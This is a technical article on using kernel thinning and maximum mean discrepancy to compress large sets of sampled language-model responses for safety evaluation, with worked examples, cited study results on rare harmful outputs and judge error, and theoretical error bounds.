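# Kernel thinning for compressing model outputs in safety evaluations, and whether maximum mean discrepancy certifies rare harmful behaviour

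## Why compress a set of model responses, and what does maximum mean discrepancy measure?

Kernel thinning is an algorithm that replaces a large sample with a small subset whose averages stay close to those of the whole. It measures closeness by the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), a distance between two collections of points. The method comes from statistical computing, where each further use of a sample point can require a great deal of computation. *Generalized Kernel Thinning* (Dwivedi and Mackey, 2021) gives the example of computational cardiology, where evaluating a function at one point means running a heart or tissue simulation that takes thousands of hours of processor time. If a thousand well-chosen points give nearly the same averages as a million, almost all of the million simulations are unnecessary.

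Safety evaluations of language models have a similar problem, because judging every response can take too long. An evaluator sends prompts to a model, samples responses, and passes each one to a judge, meaning the person, classifier or model that labels it harmful or not. The evaluator usually wants to estimate the failure rate p, the probability that the judge labels a sampled response harmful. A person who spends one minute on each response needs about 16,700 hours to judge a million of them, or roughly eight years of full-time work. The evaluator could instead keep a small part of the collection and judge only that part carefully. We call the full collection of n sampled responses the response set, and the m responses that the evaluator keeps the thinned set (the technical literature says "coreset"). The simplest way to get a thinned set, and the baseline that other methods must improve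 on, is uniform subsampling, which keeps m responses at random, each equally likely.

Response sets of this size already exist. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, released a million completions from five models. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, sampled more than fifteen million responses for a single experiment and labelled them all with a small judge model trained for the task. Judging every response is therefore possible if a cheap judge is accurate enough, but often it isn't clear that it is. Broadwater and Broadwater (2026), in *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery*, compared their automated judge with a human scorer on 200 responses and found 80% agreement. An error rate of that order matters a great deal when the true failure rate may be one in ten thousand,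 because even a 1% false alarm rate would produce about a hundred wrong flags for every real failure. This is the main reason for using an expensive judge on a few responses instead of a cheap one on all of them.

### One prompt or a pool of prompts

"Failure rate" can refer to one prompt or to many, and the difference affects what a compressed set has to preserve. Language models choose their words partly at random, so the same prompt can get a harmful response on some runs and not on others. The prompt's failure rate is the long-run share of its responses that are harmful. A benchmark's pooled failure rate is the average of its prompts' rates. A pooled rate of 1% could mean that every prompt gets a harmful response 1% of the time, or that 1% of the prompts always get one and the rest never do.

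Broadwater and Broadwater ran 5,694 prompts from AIRBench, a benchmark organised by risk category, with 5 responses per prompt and then, in a separate run, with 150. For Qwen 2.5 7B, the pooled rate of unsafe responses barely changed, from 7.50% to 7.54%, but the number of prompts with at least one unsafe response doubled, from 771 to 1,554. For Gemma 3n E4B, the pooled rate was 0.63% both times, while the number of failing prompts rose from 84 to 290. Five responses per prompt were enough to estimate the average rate but missed many of the prompts that can fail.

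If a prompt has failure rate p and the responses are independent, the probability of seeing no failure in N responses is (1 − p)^N. At p = 1/10,000, a set of five responses contains no failure 99.95% of the time. A set of 10,000 still contains none 37% of the time, and reducing that to 5% takes about 30,000 responses. Thinning only selects from responses already sampled, so it cannot recover a failure that the full set lacks.

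### Harmful responses can be rare without being absent

Most safety benchmarks sample one or a few responses per prompt. Angell and colleagues tested what this practice misses. They gave five open models with safety training the 313 plainly harmful requests in the StrongREJECT benchmark, without any jailbreak (wording designed to get around a model's refusals). The models answered each request once with greedy decoding, which always picks the most likely next token, and then 10,000 times at temperature 1.0, which samples from the model's own probabilities. The judge scored each response from 0 to 1, and a score of 0.75 or more counted as harmful.

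| Model | Queries with a harmful greedy answer | Queries with at least one harmful answer in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

The two columns differ in decoding method as well as in number of answers, so temperature may explain part of the gap. It is unlikely to explain most of it, because the share of queries with a harmful answer kept growing as samples accumulated at a fixed temperature. The ranking of the models also changed, with Llama-3.1-8B looking safer than Qwen2.5-7B until about 1,000 samples per query and less safe after that.

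The judge's errors are a more serious worry. With 10,000 attempts per query, a judge that wrongly flags one harmless response in 10,000 would raise at least one false alarm on most queries. The last row of the table is somewhat reassuring. For Olmo-3-7B, 17.9% of the queries had at least one flagged response, so if the judge's false-alarm rate is constant, it cannot be much above 2 in 100,000. At that rate, false alarms would account for at most 18 of Llama-3.1-8B's 74 percentage points. This assumes that the judge errs equally often on both models' refusals, which nobody has checked, but the error rates would have to differ greatly for false alarms to explain the result.

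Some of the rates are far below what 10,000 samples can reveal. Angell and colleagues also estimated the failure rate of each query by reweighting samples from a deliberately unsafe version of the model. For one question about spreading xenophobic attitudes, they estimated that Llama-3.1-8B fails about 1 time in 8 million. They then had another model write 25 non-adversarial paraphrases of the question, and the highest estimated failure rate among them was 28%. Picking the highest of 25 estimates may overstate the rate, but a pool of ordinary user requests evidently contains prompts whose failure rates are many orders of magnitude apart. Even low rates matter in deployment, because a model that fails once in 10,000 queries would produce a hundred harmful responses a day at a million queries a day.

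Other instability is much more common and shows up in small samples. In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2025) gave 876 harmful prompts to four models of 7 to 12 billion parameters and collected 20 responses per prompt: five random seeds at each of four temperatures. A judge labelled each response as a refusal, partial help or compliance. Depending on the model, between 18% and 28% of the prompts received more than one label across their 20 responses. Many of these flips involved partial help. When Larsen merged that label with either refusal or compliance, the share across all four models fell from 24.9% to 11.4% or 17.8%, depending on which label it was merged with.

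Some of the flips come from the judge rather than the model. In Larsen's data, the judge gave mixed labels to byte-for-byte identical responses for 9 of the 154 Qwen 2.5 prompts where such a comparison was possible, but for only 1 of 643 Llama prompts. The average flip rate among responses sampled at the same temperature rose from 7.8% at temperature 0 to 19.4% at temperature 1.0. Low temperatures do not remove the problem, and *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling* (2026) also reports harmful responses at every temperature tested. For Llama 3.1 8B, a single response matched the majority label of all 20 in 92.5% of cases. Twenty responses per prompt are unlikely to reveal behaviour much rarer than one in twenty, so these figures describe borderline prompts, where a model's behaviour varies from one response to the next. This design would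 miss most of the rare failures in the experiment by Angell and colleagues, and those failures are the hard case for compression.

### Embeddings, kernels and the functions built from them

To choose a representative subset, a program needs some numerical notion of which responses resemble each other. The usual starting point is an embedding, a list of numbers that represents a text, so that the program can compute distances between texts. A kernel then turns this into a score: it is a function k(x, y) that says how similar two responses are, scaled here so that k(x, x) = 1. A common choice is the Gaussian kernel,

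k(x, y) = exp(−d² / 2σ²),

where d is the distance between the two embeddings and σ, the bandwidth, sets what counts as near. Two responses at distance σ score 0.61, and at distance 3σ they score 0.01.

A similarity score k is a kernel only if, for any responses x₁, …, xᵣ and any weights a₁, …, aᵣ, positive or negative, the sum of aᵢaⱼk(xᵢ, xⱼ) over all pairs is never negative. Each response then corresponds to a vector of length 1 in some space, possibly of infinite dimension, and k(x, y) is the inner product of two such vectors, which equals the cosine of the angle between them. An embedding is convenient but not required. Gao and colleagues got their best results with a kernel that counts the positions at which two responses have the same token.

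To handle a pool of responses to different prompts, they use a kernel that compares two responses only if both answer the same prompt and otherwise returns zero. If the prompts are equally likely, the squared discrepancy over the whole pool is then proportional to the average of the squared discrepancies for the individual prompts. A kernel that ignores the prompt will treat two refusals as near-duplicates even when one answers a request for a poem and the other a request for a weapon.

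If we fix one response z and let the other argument vary, we get a function k(z, ·), a bump that equals 1 at z and, with a Gaussian kernel, falls off with distance. The kernel's reproducing kernel Hilbert space (RKHS) consists of weighted sums of such bumps, f(x) = a₁k(z₁, x) + … + aᵣk(zᵣ, x), together with their limits. Each function f in this space has an RKHS norm ‖f‖. For a finite sum of bumps, ‖f‖² is the sum of aᵢaⱼk(zᵢ, zⱼ) over all pairs (i, j).

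The norm measures how sharply a function varies, and one can make this exact. The value f(x) is the inner product of f with k(x, ·), which is the "reproducing" property in the name. Applying the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality to the difference of two values gives

|f(x) − f(y)| ≤ ‖f‖ · √(2 − 2k(x, y)).

Suppose a function must equal 1 on one response and 0 on another. The inequality implies that its norm must be at least 0.79 if the similarity between the responses is 0.2, and at least 7.1 if the similarity is 0.99. A function with a small norm must therefore take close values on responses whose kernel similarity is near 1.

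The function that matters in a safety evaluation is the harm indicator, which is 1 on harmful responses and 0 on all others. Its average is the failure rate. Whether the indicator lies in the RKHS, and how large its norm is if it does, depends on how the kernel places harmful responses relative to harmless ones.

### Maximum mean discrepancy

Gretton, Borgwardt and colleagues (2012), in *A Kernel Two-Sample Test*, developed the MMD as a way to decide whether two samples come from the same distribution. For distributions P and Q, it is the largest difference in averages over all functions of RKHS norm at most 1:

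MMD(P, Q) = sup over ‖f‖ ≤ 1 of (average of f under P − average of f under Q).

Rescaling extends the bound to every other function in the RKHS. The averages of a function f under P and Q differ by at most ‖f‖ · MMD(P, Q), where ‖f‖ is the function's norm. The bound is seven times looser for a function with norm 7 than for one with norm 1, and this argument gives no bound for functions outside the RKHS.

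Nobody has to search through infinitely many functions to compute this. Gretton and colleagues show that the MMD equals the distance between two points of the RKHS, namely the average bump of P and the average bump of Q. Expanding the square of that distance leaves only pairwise similarities:

MMD² = (average similarity within P) + (average similarity within Q) − 2 · (average similarity between P and Q).

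When P and Q are finite sets, the averages within a set run over all ordered pairs, including each response paired with itself. Gretton and colleagues call this version of the formula biased because they want to estimate the distance between two unknown distributions from samples. A thinned set and the response set it came from are both fully known, so the formula with self-pairs gives the exact MMD between them.

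Suppose a response set P contains three refusals, a, b and c, and one harmful response, d. The thinned set Q keeps only a, b and c. Any two different refusals have similarity 0.8, and d has similarity 0.2 to each refusal.

| Pairs | Sum of similarities | Number of pairs | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Within P | 4 × 1 + 6 × 0.8 + 6 × 0.2 = 10.0 | 16 | 0.625 |
| Within Q | 3 × 1 + 6 × 0.8 = 7.8 | 9 | 0.867 |
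| Between P and Q | 3 × 1 + 6 × 0.8 + 3 × 0.2 = 8.4 | 12 | 0.700 |

So MMD² = 0.625 + 0.867 − 1.400 = 0.092, and the MMD is 0.303. With a kernel that is never negative, the MMD is at most √2, about 1.41.

The other definition gives the same number. The function that attains the maximum, which Gretton and colleagues call the witness function, is proportional to the average similarity to P minus the average similarity to Q. This difference is 0.4 − 0.2 = 0.2 at d and 0.7 − 0.867 = −0.167 at each refusal. Dividing by 0.303 gives the function a norm of 1, with values of 0.66 at d and −0.55 at the refusals. The function then averages −0.25 over P and −0.55 over Q, a difference of 0.30. In this small case the witness function is highest at the harmful response, because d is the only thing the thinned set has lost.

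If the harmful answer d instead opens like a refusal and has similarity 0.7 to the three real refusals, the same calculation gives an MMD² of 0.029 and an MMD of 0.171, a little over half the earlier value. The failure rate still drops from one in four to zero.

Papers define the MMD differently. Gao and colleagues define it as the squared distance, which would make the MMD in the first example 0.092, while *Regularized f-Divergence Kernel Tests* (2026) keeps the older, unsquared definition. The difference is easy to overlook and matters most for small values, since squaring a distance of 0.01 gives 0.0001. Here MMD always means the unsquared distance.

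The MMD has already been used to detect differences between sets of model responses. Gao and colleagues compared the responses of 31 commercial endpoints for Llama models with those of the original weights, and their test flagged 11 endpoints as serving something different. They were looking for a large MMD, whereas someone who thins a response set wants a small one and hopes to conclude that nothing important has changed, which is harder to establish. Their test had much less power to detect a switch to lower numerical precision, because the MMD between the two sets of responses was very small under the kernel they used.

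If a model fails once in every ten thousand responses, a set of a million responses contains about a hundred harmful ones. An evaluator who thins that set to a thousand responses for a careful judge needs to know whether the thinned set is likely to include any of the hundred. If the judge finds none, the evaluator also needs to know whether a small MMD between the thinned set and the full set puts an upper limit on the model's failure rate.

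## How does kernel thinning choose the subset?

The way the algorithm picks the thousand responses it keeps determines whether any of the hundred harmful ones reach the careful judge. Dwivedi and Mackey (2021), in *Kernel Thinning*, designed the algorithm for the output of Markov chain Monte Carlo, a family of methods that explore a complicated distribution by taking many small random steps. This output is long and repetitive, so researchers usually shorten it by keeping, say, every thousandth point, which is called standard thinning. Cutting n points to √n this way raises the typical error of an average from the order of n^(−1/2) to n^(−1/4), or from about 0.001 to about 0.03 for a million points. Dwivedi and Mackey wanted to keep only √n points and lose much less accuracy.

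Kernel thinning can be applied to a language model's responses even though they do not form such a chain. It accepts any ordered list of points, as long as nobody chose the order using knowledge of the algorithm's random draws. The algorithm has two stages. KT-SPLIT repeatedly applies an operation called kernel halving to divide the list into many equal-sized subsets that each resemble the full list. KT-SWAP then picks the best subset and improves it one point at a time.

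### Kernel halving

Kernel halving divides a list of n responses into two halves of equal size. Let ψ be the sum of the bumps k(z, ·) over the second half minus the same sum over the first half. If ψ were zero everywhere, the halves would have the same average bump, and each would have an MMD of zero to the full list. In general, the average bump of the full list minus that of the first half is ψ/n, so

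MMD(full list, first half) = ‖ψ‖ / n.

The aim is therefore to keep ψ small as the list goes by. The algorithm takes the responses in pairs and sends one member of each pair to each half, in five steps:

1. Take the next two responses, x and x′, and form the difference of their kernel functions, f = k(x, ·) − k(x′, ·). Its squared norm is b² = k(x, x) + k(x′, x′) − 2k(x, x′), which is 2 − 2k(x, x′) when k(x, x) = 1.
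2. Compute the running imbalance α = ψ(x) − ψ(x′) from the pairs already placed. If α is positive, the second half has the larger surplus near x, so the first half needs x more than it needs x′.
3. Set the swap threshold a = max(b · s · √(2 ln(2/δ)), b²). Here s is a running scale that starts at zero, and δ is a small probability that the user chooses.
4. Send x to the first half and x′ to the second, but swap the two with probability ½(1 − α/a). If this formula gives a number below 0 or above 1, use 0 or 1.
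5. Update ψ, and replace s² by s² + b² · max(0, 1 + (b² − 2a)s²/a²).

Placing a pair of responses changes ‖ψ‖² by b² − 2|α| if the assignment works against the existing imbalance between the halves, and by b² + 2|α| if it adds to it. Step 4 makes the balancing assignment more likely, and its probability rises as the halves become more lopsided.

Kernel thinning sometimes departs from the balancing option because randomness keeps the error centred on zero. Over repeated runs, each half matches the full list on average, and the errors of successive halvings tend to cancel. Greedy sign selection always takes the balancing option, but Dwivedi and Mackey knew of no proof that it beats random sampling for kernels like the Gaussian.

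The scale s limits how much ψ can vary between runs in any one direction. The algorithm uses s to set the threshold a so that |α| exceeds a in a given round with probability at most δ. The theory covers the runs in which |α| never exceeds a. If x and x′ are identical, as two stock refusals may well be, then b and a are both zero and either assignment gives the same result.

Kernel thinning builds on the self-balancing walk of Alweiss and colleagues (2021), which assigns plus and minus signs to a stream of vectors so that the signed sum stays small. Dwivedi and Mackey extended the walk from vectors to functions, using differences between kernel functions centred at pairs of data points.

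### Eight points on a line

Suppose eight responses have one-number embeddings 0, 1, …, 7 and arrive in the order 1, 5, 2, 6, 0, 4, 3, 7. The kernel is Gaussian with bandwidth 1, so the similarity is 0.607 at distance 1, 0.135 at distance 2, 0.011 at distance 3, and below 0.001 beyond that. The experiments in *Generalized Kernel Thinning* use δ = 1/(2n), which here gives δ = 1/16 and √(2 ln(2/δ)) = 2.633. The two embeddings in each pair are 4 apart, so b² is 2.00 in every round.

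In the first round there is no imbalance yet, so the swap probability is 1/2. Suppose the coin flip leaves 1 in the first half and 5 in the second. The scale s² becomes 2.00.

The second pair is 2 and 6. The function ψ is now k(5, ·) − k(1, ·), which equals 0.011 − 0.607 = −0.595 at 2 and 0.607 at 6, so α = −1.20. The threshold is 2.00 × 2.633 = 5.26, and the swap probability is ½(1 + 1.20/5.26) = 0.614. (Results are computed from unrounded values.) The first half already holds 1, a close neighbour of 2, so the algorithm is more likely to give it 6. The table uses the more likely outcome in each later round.

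| Pair | α | Threshold a | Swap probability | Outcome | First half | Second half |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 5 | 0 | 2.00 | 0.500 | no swap | 1 | 5 |
| 2, 6 | −1.20 | 5.26 | 0.614 | swap | 1, 6 | 5, 2 |
| 0, 4 | −1.07 | 6.19 | 0.586 | swap | 1, 6, 4 | 5, 2, 0 |
| 3, 7 | 0.48 | 6.73 | 0.464 | no swap | 1, 6, 4, 3 | 5, 2, 0, 7 |

Both halves have a mean of 3.5, the same as the full list. The final ‖ψ‖² is 2.50, which gives an MMD of 1.58/8 = 0.197 between either half and the full list. The algorithm produces this division 19% of the time, whereas fair coin flips would produce it 12.5% of the time.

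For comparison, Carrell, Gong and colleagues (2025), in *Low-Rank Thinning*, give the exact average of the squared MMD under uniform subsampling. With k(x, x) = 1 it is

(1/m) · (n − m)/(n − 1) · (1 − average similarity within the full list).

The average similarity here is 0.285, so four points chosen uniformly have a root-mean-square MMD of 0.320. The figure for kernel halving, averaged over all its possible outcomes, is 0.318, so it gains almost nothing on these eight points in this order. The swap probabilities stay close to one half, and eight points are too few for an imbalance to build up and need correcting.

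The correction matters a great deal on long lists, because fair coins would add b² to s² with every pair. Kernel halving keeps s² at or below ¼(c + 1/c)² times the largest b², where c = √(2 ln(2/δ)). For a list of about a million responses and δ = 1/(2n), that ceiling is about 16, whereas fair coins would let s² reach about a million.

The order of the list also affects the result, and the evaluator can choose it. If the same eight points are paired with their neighbours (0 with 1, 2 with 3, and so on), b² falls to 0.79, and even choosing from each pair with a fair coin gives a root-mean-square MMD of 0.222. It may therefore be worthwhile to sort a response set so that similar responses are next to each other. This is allowed because the sorting does not depend on the algorithm's random draws.

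Carrell and colleagues also propose a simpler threshold, a = b · b_max · (½ + ln(2n/δ)), where b_max is the largest b so far and δ/2 is now the failure probability for the whole run. This threshold removes the need to update s, but it favours balance somewhat less strongly. In the example, with the same total failure probability of one quarter, the threshold is 7.93 in every round, and the swap probability for the second pair drops from 0.614 to 0.576.

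### From one halving to a thinned set

KT-SPLIT halves the list, then halves each half, and continues until the pieces have the desired size. After t halvings there are 2^t candidate subsets of n/2^t responses each, and each response in the full set belongs to exactly one of them. With n = 1,048,576 responses and t = 10, there are 1,024 candidates of m = 1,024 responses. (Here m is always the size of the thinned set, whereas Dwivedi and Mackey use m for the number of halvings.) The algorithm can do all the halvings in a single pass through the list, because as soon as a subset has gained two new responses, it can assign one to each of that subset's two halves.

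KT-SWAP works in two steps:

- It adds one more candidate from a baseline method, such as standard thinning or uniform subsampling, computes the MMD between every candidate and the full set, and keeps the candidate with the smallest.
- It goes through the kept responses one by one. For each position it tries every response in the full set and installs the one that gives the lowest MMD, which may be the response already there.

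Neither step can raise the MMD above the baseline's, so in every run the final subset is at least as close to the full set as the baseline subset was. This requires no assumptions about the data.

In the eight-point example, the two halves tie at an MMD of 0.197, as they always do after a single halving. The baseline, which keeps every second point of the input (5, 6, 4, 7), has a higher MMD of 0.477, so KT-SWAP starts from the first half. It goes through the points in order of arrival and replaces only 4, with 5, which lowers the MMD from 0.197 to 0.196. The published algorithm stops after this one pass. A second pass would replace 6 with 7 and arrive at 1, 3, 5, 7, whose MMD of 0.127 is the lowest possible for four distinct points from the eight. Halving alone could not have found this set, because 1 and 5 arrived as a pair and halving always separates a pair. For an evaluator with computing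 time to spare, extra passes look like an easy way to lower the MMD.

KT-SWAP can choose a response that the thinned set already contains, because it searches the whole response set at each position and has no rule against repeats. A judge gains nothing from reading the same response twice, so an implementation for safety evaluations should exclude repeats.

### The split kernel

The two stages need not use the same kernel. KT-SWAP works with the target kernel k, the one that defines the MMD the evaluator cares about. KT-SPLIT works with a split kernel, and in the original algorithm this is a square-root kernel of k, meaning a kernel k_rt that satisfies

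k(x, y) = ∫ k_rt(x, z) k_rt(y, z) dz.

If k is Gaussian with bandwidth σ, then k_rt is Gaussian with bandwidth σ/√2, up to a constant factor that doesn't affect the algorithm. The narrower kernel responds to finer differences. In the eight-point example, it lowers the similarity at distance 1 from 0.607 to 0.368 and the swap probability for the second pair from 0.614 to 0.570. Dwivedi and Mackey needed k_rt to prove that halving gives a small MMD under k. They showed that halving keeps the subset's average of k_rt bumps close to the full list's at every point, and that this closeness implies a small MMD under k.

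The square root is hard to use with text. The integral that defines it runs over lists of numbers, so a kernel that counts matching tokens has no square root in this sense. The Laplace kernel, exp(−d/σ), has none either. Even when a square root exists, the error bounds that rely on it worsen exponentially with the embedding dimension for common kernels, and text embeddings often have hundreds of dimensions.

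In *Generalized Kernel Thinning*, Dwivedi and Mackey showed that KT-SPLIT can use the target kernel directly. This version, target KT, works with any kernel on any kind of object, including token sequences. In their tests with Gaussian data and a Gaussian kernel, its MMD closely tracked that of the square-root version in up to 100 dimensions. Target KT has a weaker guarantee for rough kernels, and for the Laplace kernel its bound on the MMD is no better than the one for random sampling.

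To cover those cases they introduced power kernels, which lie between the target kernel (power 1) and its square root (power ½). The variant KT+ splits with a sum of the two, each divided by its largest value:

k/‖k‖∞ + k_α/‖k_α‖∞,

where k_α is the power kernel (this α is the power and has nothing to do with the imbalance above). KT+ keeps the better MMD bound of the power kernel as well as target KT's bound for single functions, in which the dimension does not appear. For embedded text the gain is doubtful, though. With a Laplace kernel in d dimensions the theory requires a power above d/(d + 1). For an embedding of 768 numbers that is 0.9987, so the power kernel is almost the target kernel itself. Target KT therefore seems the natural default for response sets.

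### Running time and Compress++

Kernel halving computes α for a new pair by comparing both responses with every response it has already placed. Halving the full list takes about n²/2 kernel evaluations, the next two halvings take n²/4 together, and so on, for a total just below n². KT-SWAP adds evaluations of the same order. For a million responses, this means roughly 10¹² evaluations. *Distribution Compression in Near-Linear Time* (Shetty, Dwivedi and Mackey, 2021) reports that, on a single processor core, thinning 65,000 points in 10 dimensions took 20 minutes and thinning 250,000 points in 100 dimensions took more than a day.

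Their remedy, Compress++, avoids running the halving step on long lists. Its main part is a recursive procedure called Compress:

1. Divide the list into four equal parts.
2. Apply Compress to each part. A part that has shrunk to 4^g responses comes back unchanged, where g is a whole number that the user sets.
3. Join the four results and halve the joined list once.

This returns 2^g · √n of the n responses. Compress++ then runs ordinary kernel thinning on that much shorter list to reduce it to √n.

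With n = 1,048,576 and g = 4, the setting in the experiments, Compress starts from 4,096 blocks of 256 responses. It joins them in fours and halves each group of 1,024 to 512, then joins four of those and halves 2,048 to 1,024. The sixth round joins the last four lists into one of 32,768 and halves it to 16,384, and the final thinning reduces these to 1,024. No halving processes more than 32,768 responses. Each round takes about the same amount of computation, because every time the lists double in length, their number falls by a factor of four.

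Shetty and colleagues show that if thinning n points takes n² evaluations, the total number of evaluations is at most 4^(g+1) · n · (log₄ n − g) + 4^g · n. For a million responses, this bound gives the following figures.

| Method (n = 1,048,576, m = 1,024) | Kernel evaluations |
|---|---|
| Uniform subsampling | none |
| Kernel thinning | about 1.1 × 10¹² |
| Compress++ with g = 7 | at most 2.2 × 10¹¹ |
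| Compress++ with g = 4 | at most 6.7 × 10⁹ |

The row for g = 7 shows the trade-off in choosing g. At this size, the theorem that limits the increase in the MMD bound to a factor of 4 requires g = 7, which gives only about a fivefold saving. With g = 4 the saving is more than 160-fold, but only a weaker theorem applies, which covers the error for each function individually. In the experiments, g = 4 gave an MMD equal or close to that of full kernel thinning. Thinning the 65,000 points took 1.5 minutes instead of 20, and thinning the 250,000 points took less than an hour.

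### A million embedded responses

Scaled up to a million responses, these timings imply that full kernel thinning would take more than two weeks on one core with embeddings of 100 numbers, and Compress++ about five hours at most. Embeddings of 1,000 numbers would make each kernel evaluation up to ten times slower. A graphics processor can do much better than a single core because the kernel values do not depend on the coin flips, so it can compute them in large blocks. Only a signed sum must run in sequence. Memory is not much of an obstacle, since the embeddings fill about 4 gigabytes and the algorithm can recompute similarities instead of storing all 10¹² of them. With either method, the running time is small compared with the 16,700 hours a person would need to judge the full set at a minute per response. Judging the 1,024 responses that remain would take about 17 hours.

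Kernel thinning takes even less computation in two special cases. In the first, the kernel is zero for responses to different prompts, like the one that Gao and colleagues use. If the evaluator lists the responses prompt by prompt, the algorithm then needs to compare each pair only with earlier responses to the same prompt. With 100 prompts and 10,000 responses to each, this reduces the computation for the first halving by a factor of 100. The second case is the linear kernel, which is the inner product of two embeddings. ψ is then a list of d numbers, and Carrell and colleagues show that one halving takes time proportional to n · d. But the MMD under a linear kernel is only the distance between the mean embeddings of the two sets, so the subset need not match the full set in any other respect.

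An evaluator may also want to thin responses while the model is still producing them. In *Express Language Modeling*, Gong, Dwivedi and colleagues (2026) built a streaming version of kernel halving to shrink the cache of earlier tokens that a language model uses when generating text. It never holds more than six times the target number of points, however long the stream runs, and it attaches weights to the points it keeps. On a set of competition mathematics problems, the system retained 99% of the full cache's accuracy at 61% of its size. The streaming procedure isn't specific to caches, so it should also work for sampled responses.

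### Uniform subsampling and kernel herding

Uniform subsampling needs no embedding, no kernel and almost no computation. Because it selects responses without regard to their content, it may by chance over-represent some regions of the embedding space and under-represent others. Kernel thinning uses kernel evaluations to reduce these imbalances.

Kernel herding is an older alternative that also uses a kernel. *Bilateral Distribution Compression* (2025) describes it as building the subset greedily, each time adding the point that brings the MMD lowest and keeping all earlier choices. On the eight points above, it would pick 3, 6, 1 and 5, in that order (or the mirror image, since 3 and 4 tie for first place). This happens to be the set that KT-SWAP reached after one pass. Herding involves no randomness apart from ties, and the computation it needs also grows with n². Kernel thinning always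 returns a subset of its input, but some uses of herding search over all possible points and may return points that were never in the data. An evaluator using herding would have to restrict the search to real responses, because a judge cannot read an embedding that belongs to no text.

The two methods differ more in theory than in their results so far. Herding often does well in practice, but for kernels like the Gaussian its best proven rate is no better than that of random sampling. When Shetty and colleagues also ran herding inside Compress++, the time for 250,000 points in 100 dimensions fell from more than 11 hours to 14 minutes. In low dimensions the accelerated version was consistently more accurate than the original, which they could not explain.

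## What do the guarantees promise, and how well does the method perform?

Theorems about kernel thinning bound how far averages over the thinned set can differ from averages over the response set. Some bounds apply to one function at a time, and others to every function in the RKHS at once. For text, this is the most important difference, because a bound on all functions at once can grow enormously with the number of embedding dimensions. The running example is again 1,048,576 responses thinned to 1,024, with a 5% chance of failure allowed for each bound.

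### One function, fixed in advance

In *Generalized Kernel Thinning*, Dwivedi and Mackey bound the error for a single function f in the RKHS of the split kernel. Suppose the user accepts a total failure probability η and sets the δ of every round to η/n. For t halvings and a kernel with k(x, x) = 1, their Theorem 1 implies that, with probability at least 1 − η,

|average of f over the response set − average of f over the thinned set| ≤ ‖f‖ · ν · √(2 ln(4/η)),

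where ν = (2 / (√3 · m)) · √(ln(6tm/η)).

In the running example ν is 0.0042 and the right-hand side is 0.0125 · ‖f‖.

Only the algorithm's coin flips are random. The response set is fixed and can come from any distribution. The theorem assumes that neither the order of the list nor the function f depends on the coin flips, so it gives no guarantee for a function that an evaluator chooses after reading the thinned set. It applies to one KT-SPLIT candidate fixed in advance, such as the first, but not to the set KT-SWAP produces by picking the best candidate and exchanging its members.

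The bound depends on the scale s from kernel halving. For a fixed f, the imbalance between the two halves behaves no worse than a Gaussian variable with standard deviation s · ‖f‖, and s stays small however long the list is. The error is the imbalance divided by the length of the list. Each halving starts with a list half as long as the previous one, so it adds roughly twice as much error. Most of the total error therefore comes from the last few halvings.

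The number of embedding dimensions does not appear in the formula, but it can still affect ‖f‖, because representing the same labels may require a function of larger norm under one embedding than another.

Carrell and colleagues show that uniform subsampling satisfies a bound of the same form with ν = 1/√m. For 1,024 responses this gives 0.085 · ‖f‖, and uniform subsampling would need about 47,000 responses to reach 0.0125 · ‖f‖. The bound for the faster Compress procedure lies between these two values. Chen, Kanagawa and colleagues (2026) state the single-function bound for Compress with explicit constants in *Thinned Mean Field Langevin Dynamics*, and it is 0.040 · ‖f‖ for 1,024 responses out of a million.

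This comparison somewhat overstates the advantage of kernel thinning. The error of uniform subsampling depends on the standard deviation of f over the response set, which is never larger than ‖f‖ and can be much smaller. In the example, 95% of uniform subsamples have an error below about 0.061 standard deviations. The guarantee for kernel thinning improves on this only if the norm of f is less than about five times its standard deviation. A function that is flat almost everywhere except for one sharp peak, such as the indicator of a rare failure, can easily violate that condition.

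### All functions at once

The MMD is the largest error over all functions of norm at most 1, so bounding it takes more than the single-function theorem. For target KT, Theorem 2 of Dwivedi and Mackey gives, again with probability at least 1 − η,

MMD(response set, thinned set) ≤ 2ε + (1/m) · √((8/3) · ln(6tm/η) · (ln(8/η) + M(ε))).

Here M(ε) is the logarithm of a covering number, the length of the shortest list of functions such that every function of norm at most 1 is within ε of some function on the list at every response. The proof applies the single-function bound to every function on the list, which is why M(ε) appears in the bound. The term 2ε accounts for the gap between a function and its nearest neighbour on the list. The inequality holds for any ε between 0 and 1, so one can use the value that gives the smallest total. Unlike the single-function bound, it also holds after KT-SWAP,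 because no swap raises the MMD.

The guarantee depends on the dimension d of the embeddings through M(ε). For smooth kernels such as the Gaussian, M(ε) grows like r^d times a power of ln(1/ε), where r is the radius of a ball that contains the embeddings. For kernels with fewer derivatives, which need much longer lists, M(ε) grows like a power of 1/ε. The table gives the resulting rates for thinning n points to √n when the data have light tails, up to constants that depend on d. The rate for uniform subsampling is n^(−1/4) in every row.

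| Kernel | Target KT | KT+ |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian | (ln n)^(3d/4 + 1) / √(n · (ln ln n)^d) | (ln n)^(d/4 + 1/2) · √(ln ln n) / √n |
| Sinc | (ln n)² / √n | (ln n)² / √n |
| Laplace | n^(−1/4) | about n^(−1/(4α)), for a power α above d/(d + 1) |

For fixed d, the first two rows are n^(−1/2) up to logarithmic factors, which are not small. At n = 1,048,576, each extra dimension multiplies the first entry of the Gaussian row by about 4.4, and at four dimensions the entry exceeds √2, the largest value the MMD can take with this kernel. This threshold is rough because the entries omit constants, but such a bound clearly cannot help with embeddings that have several hundred dimensions.

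An evaluator can partly avoid this problem by using the pairwise formula after thinning to compute the exact MMD between the full and thinned sets, instead of relying on a worst-case bound. The evaluator can't do the same for the average of the judge's labels, because computing the true error would require judging the whole response set.

### Rank in place of dimension

Embeddings may have hundreds of coordinates and still vary mainly in a few directions. Carrell and colleagues prove a bound that takes advantage of this. The kernel matrix contains the similarity of every pair of responses, and its eigenvalues λ₁ ≥ λ₂ ≥ … add up to n when k(x, x) = 1. For any thinning method with parameter ν and any whole number r up to n,

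MMD² ≤ ν² · (e²r + e · ln(1/δ′)) + λᵣ₊₁ · (1/m − 1/n),

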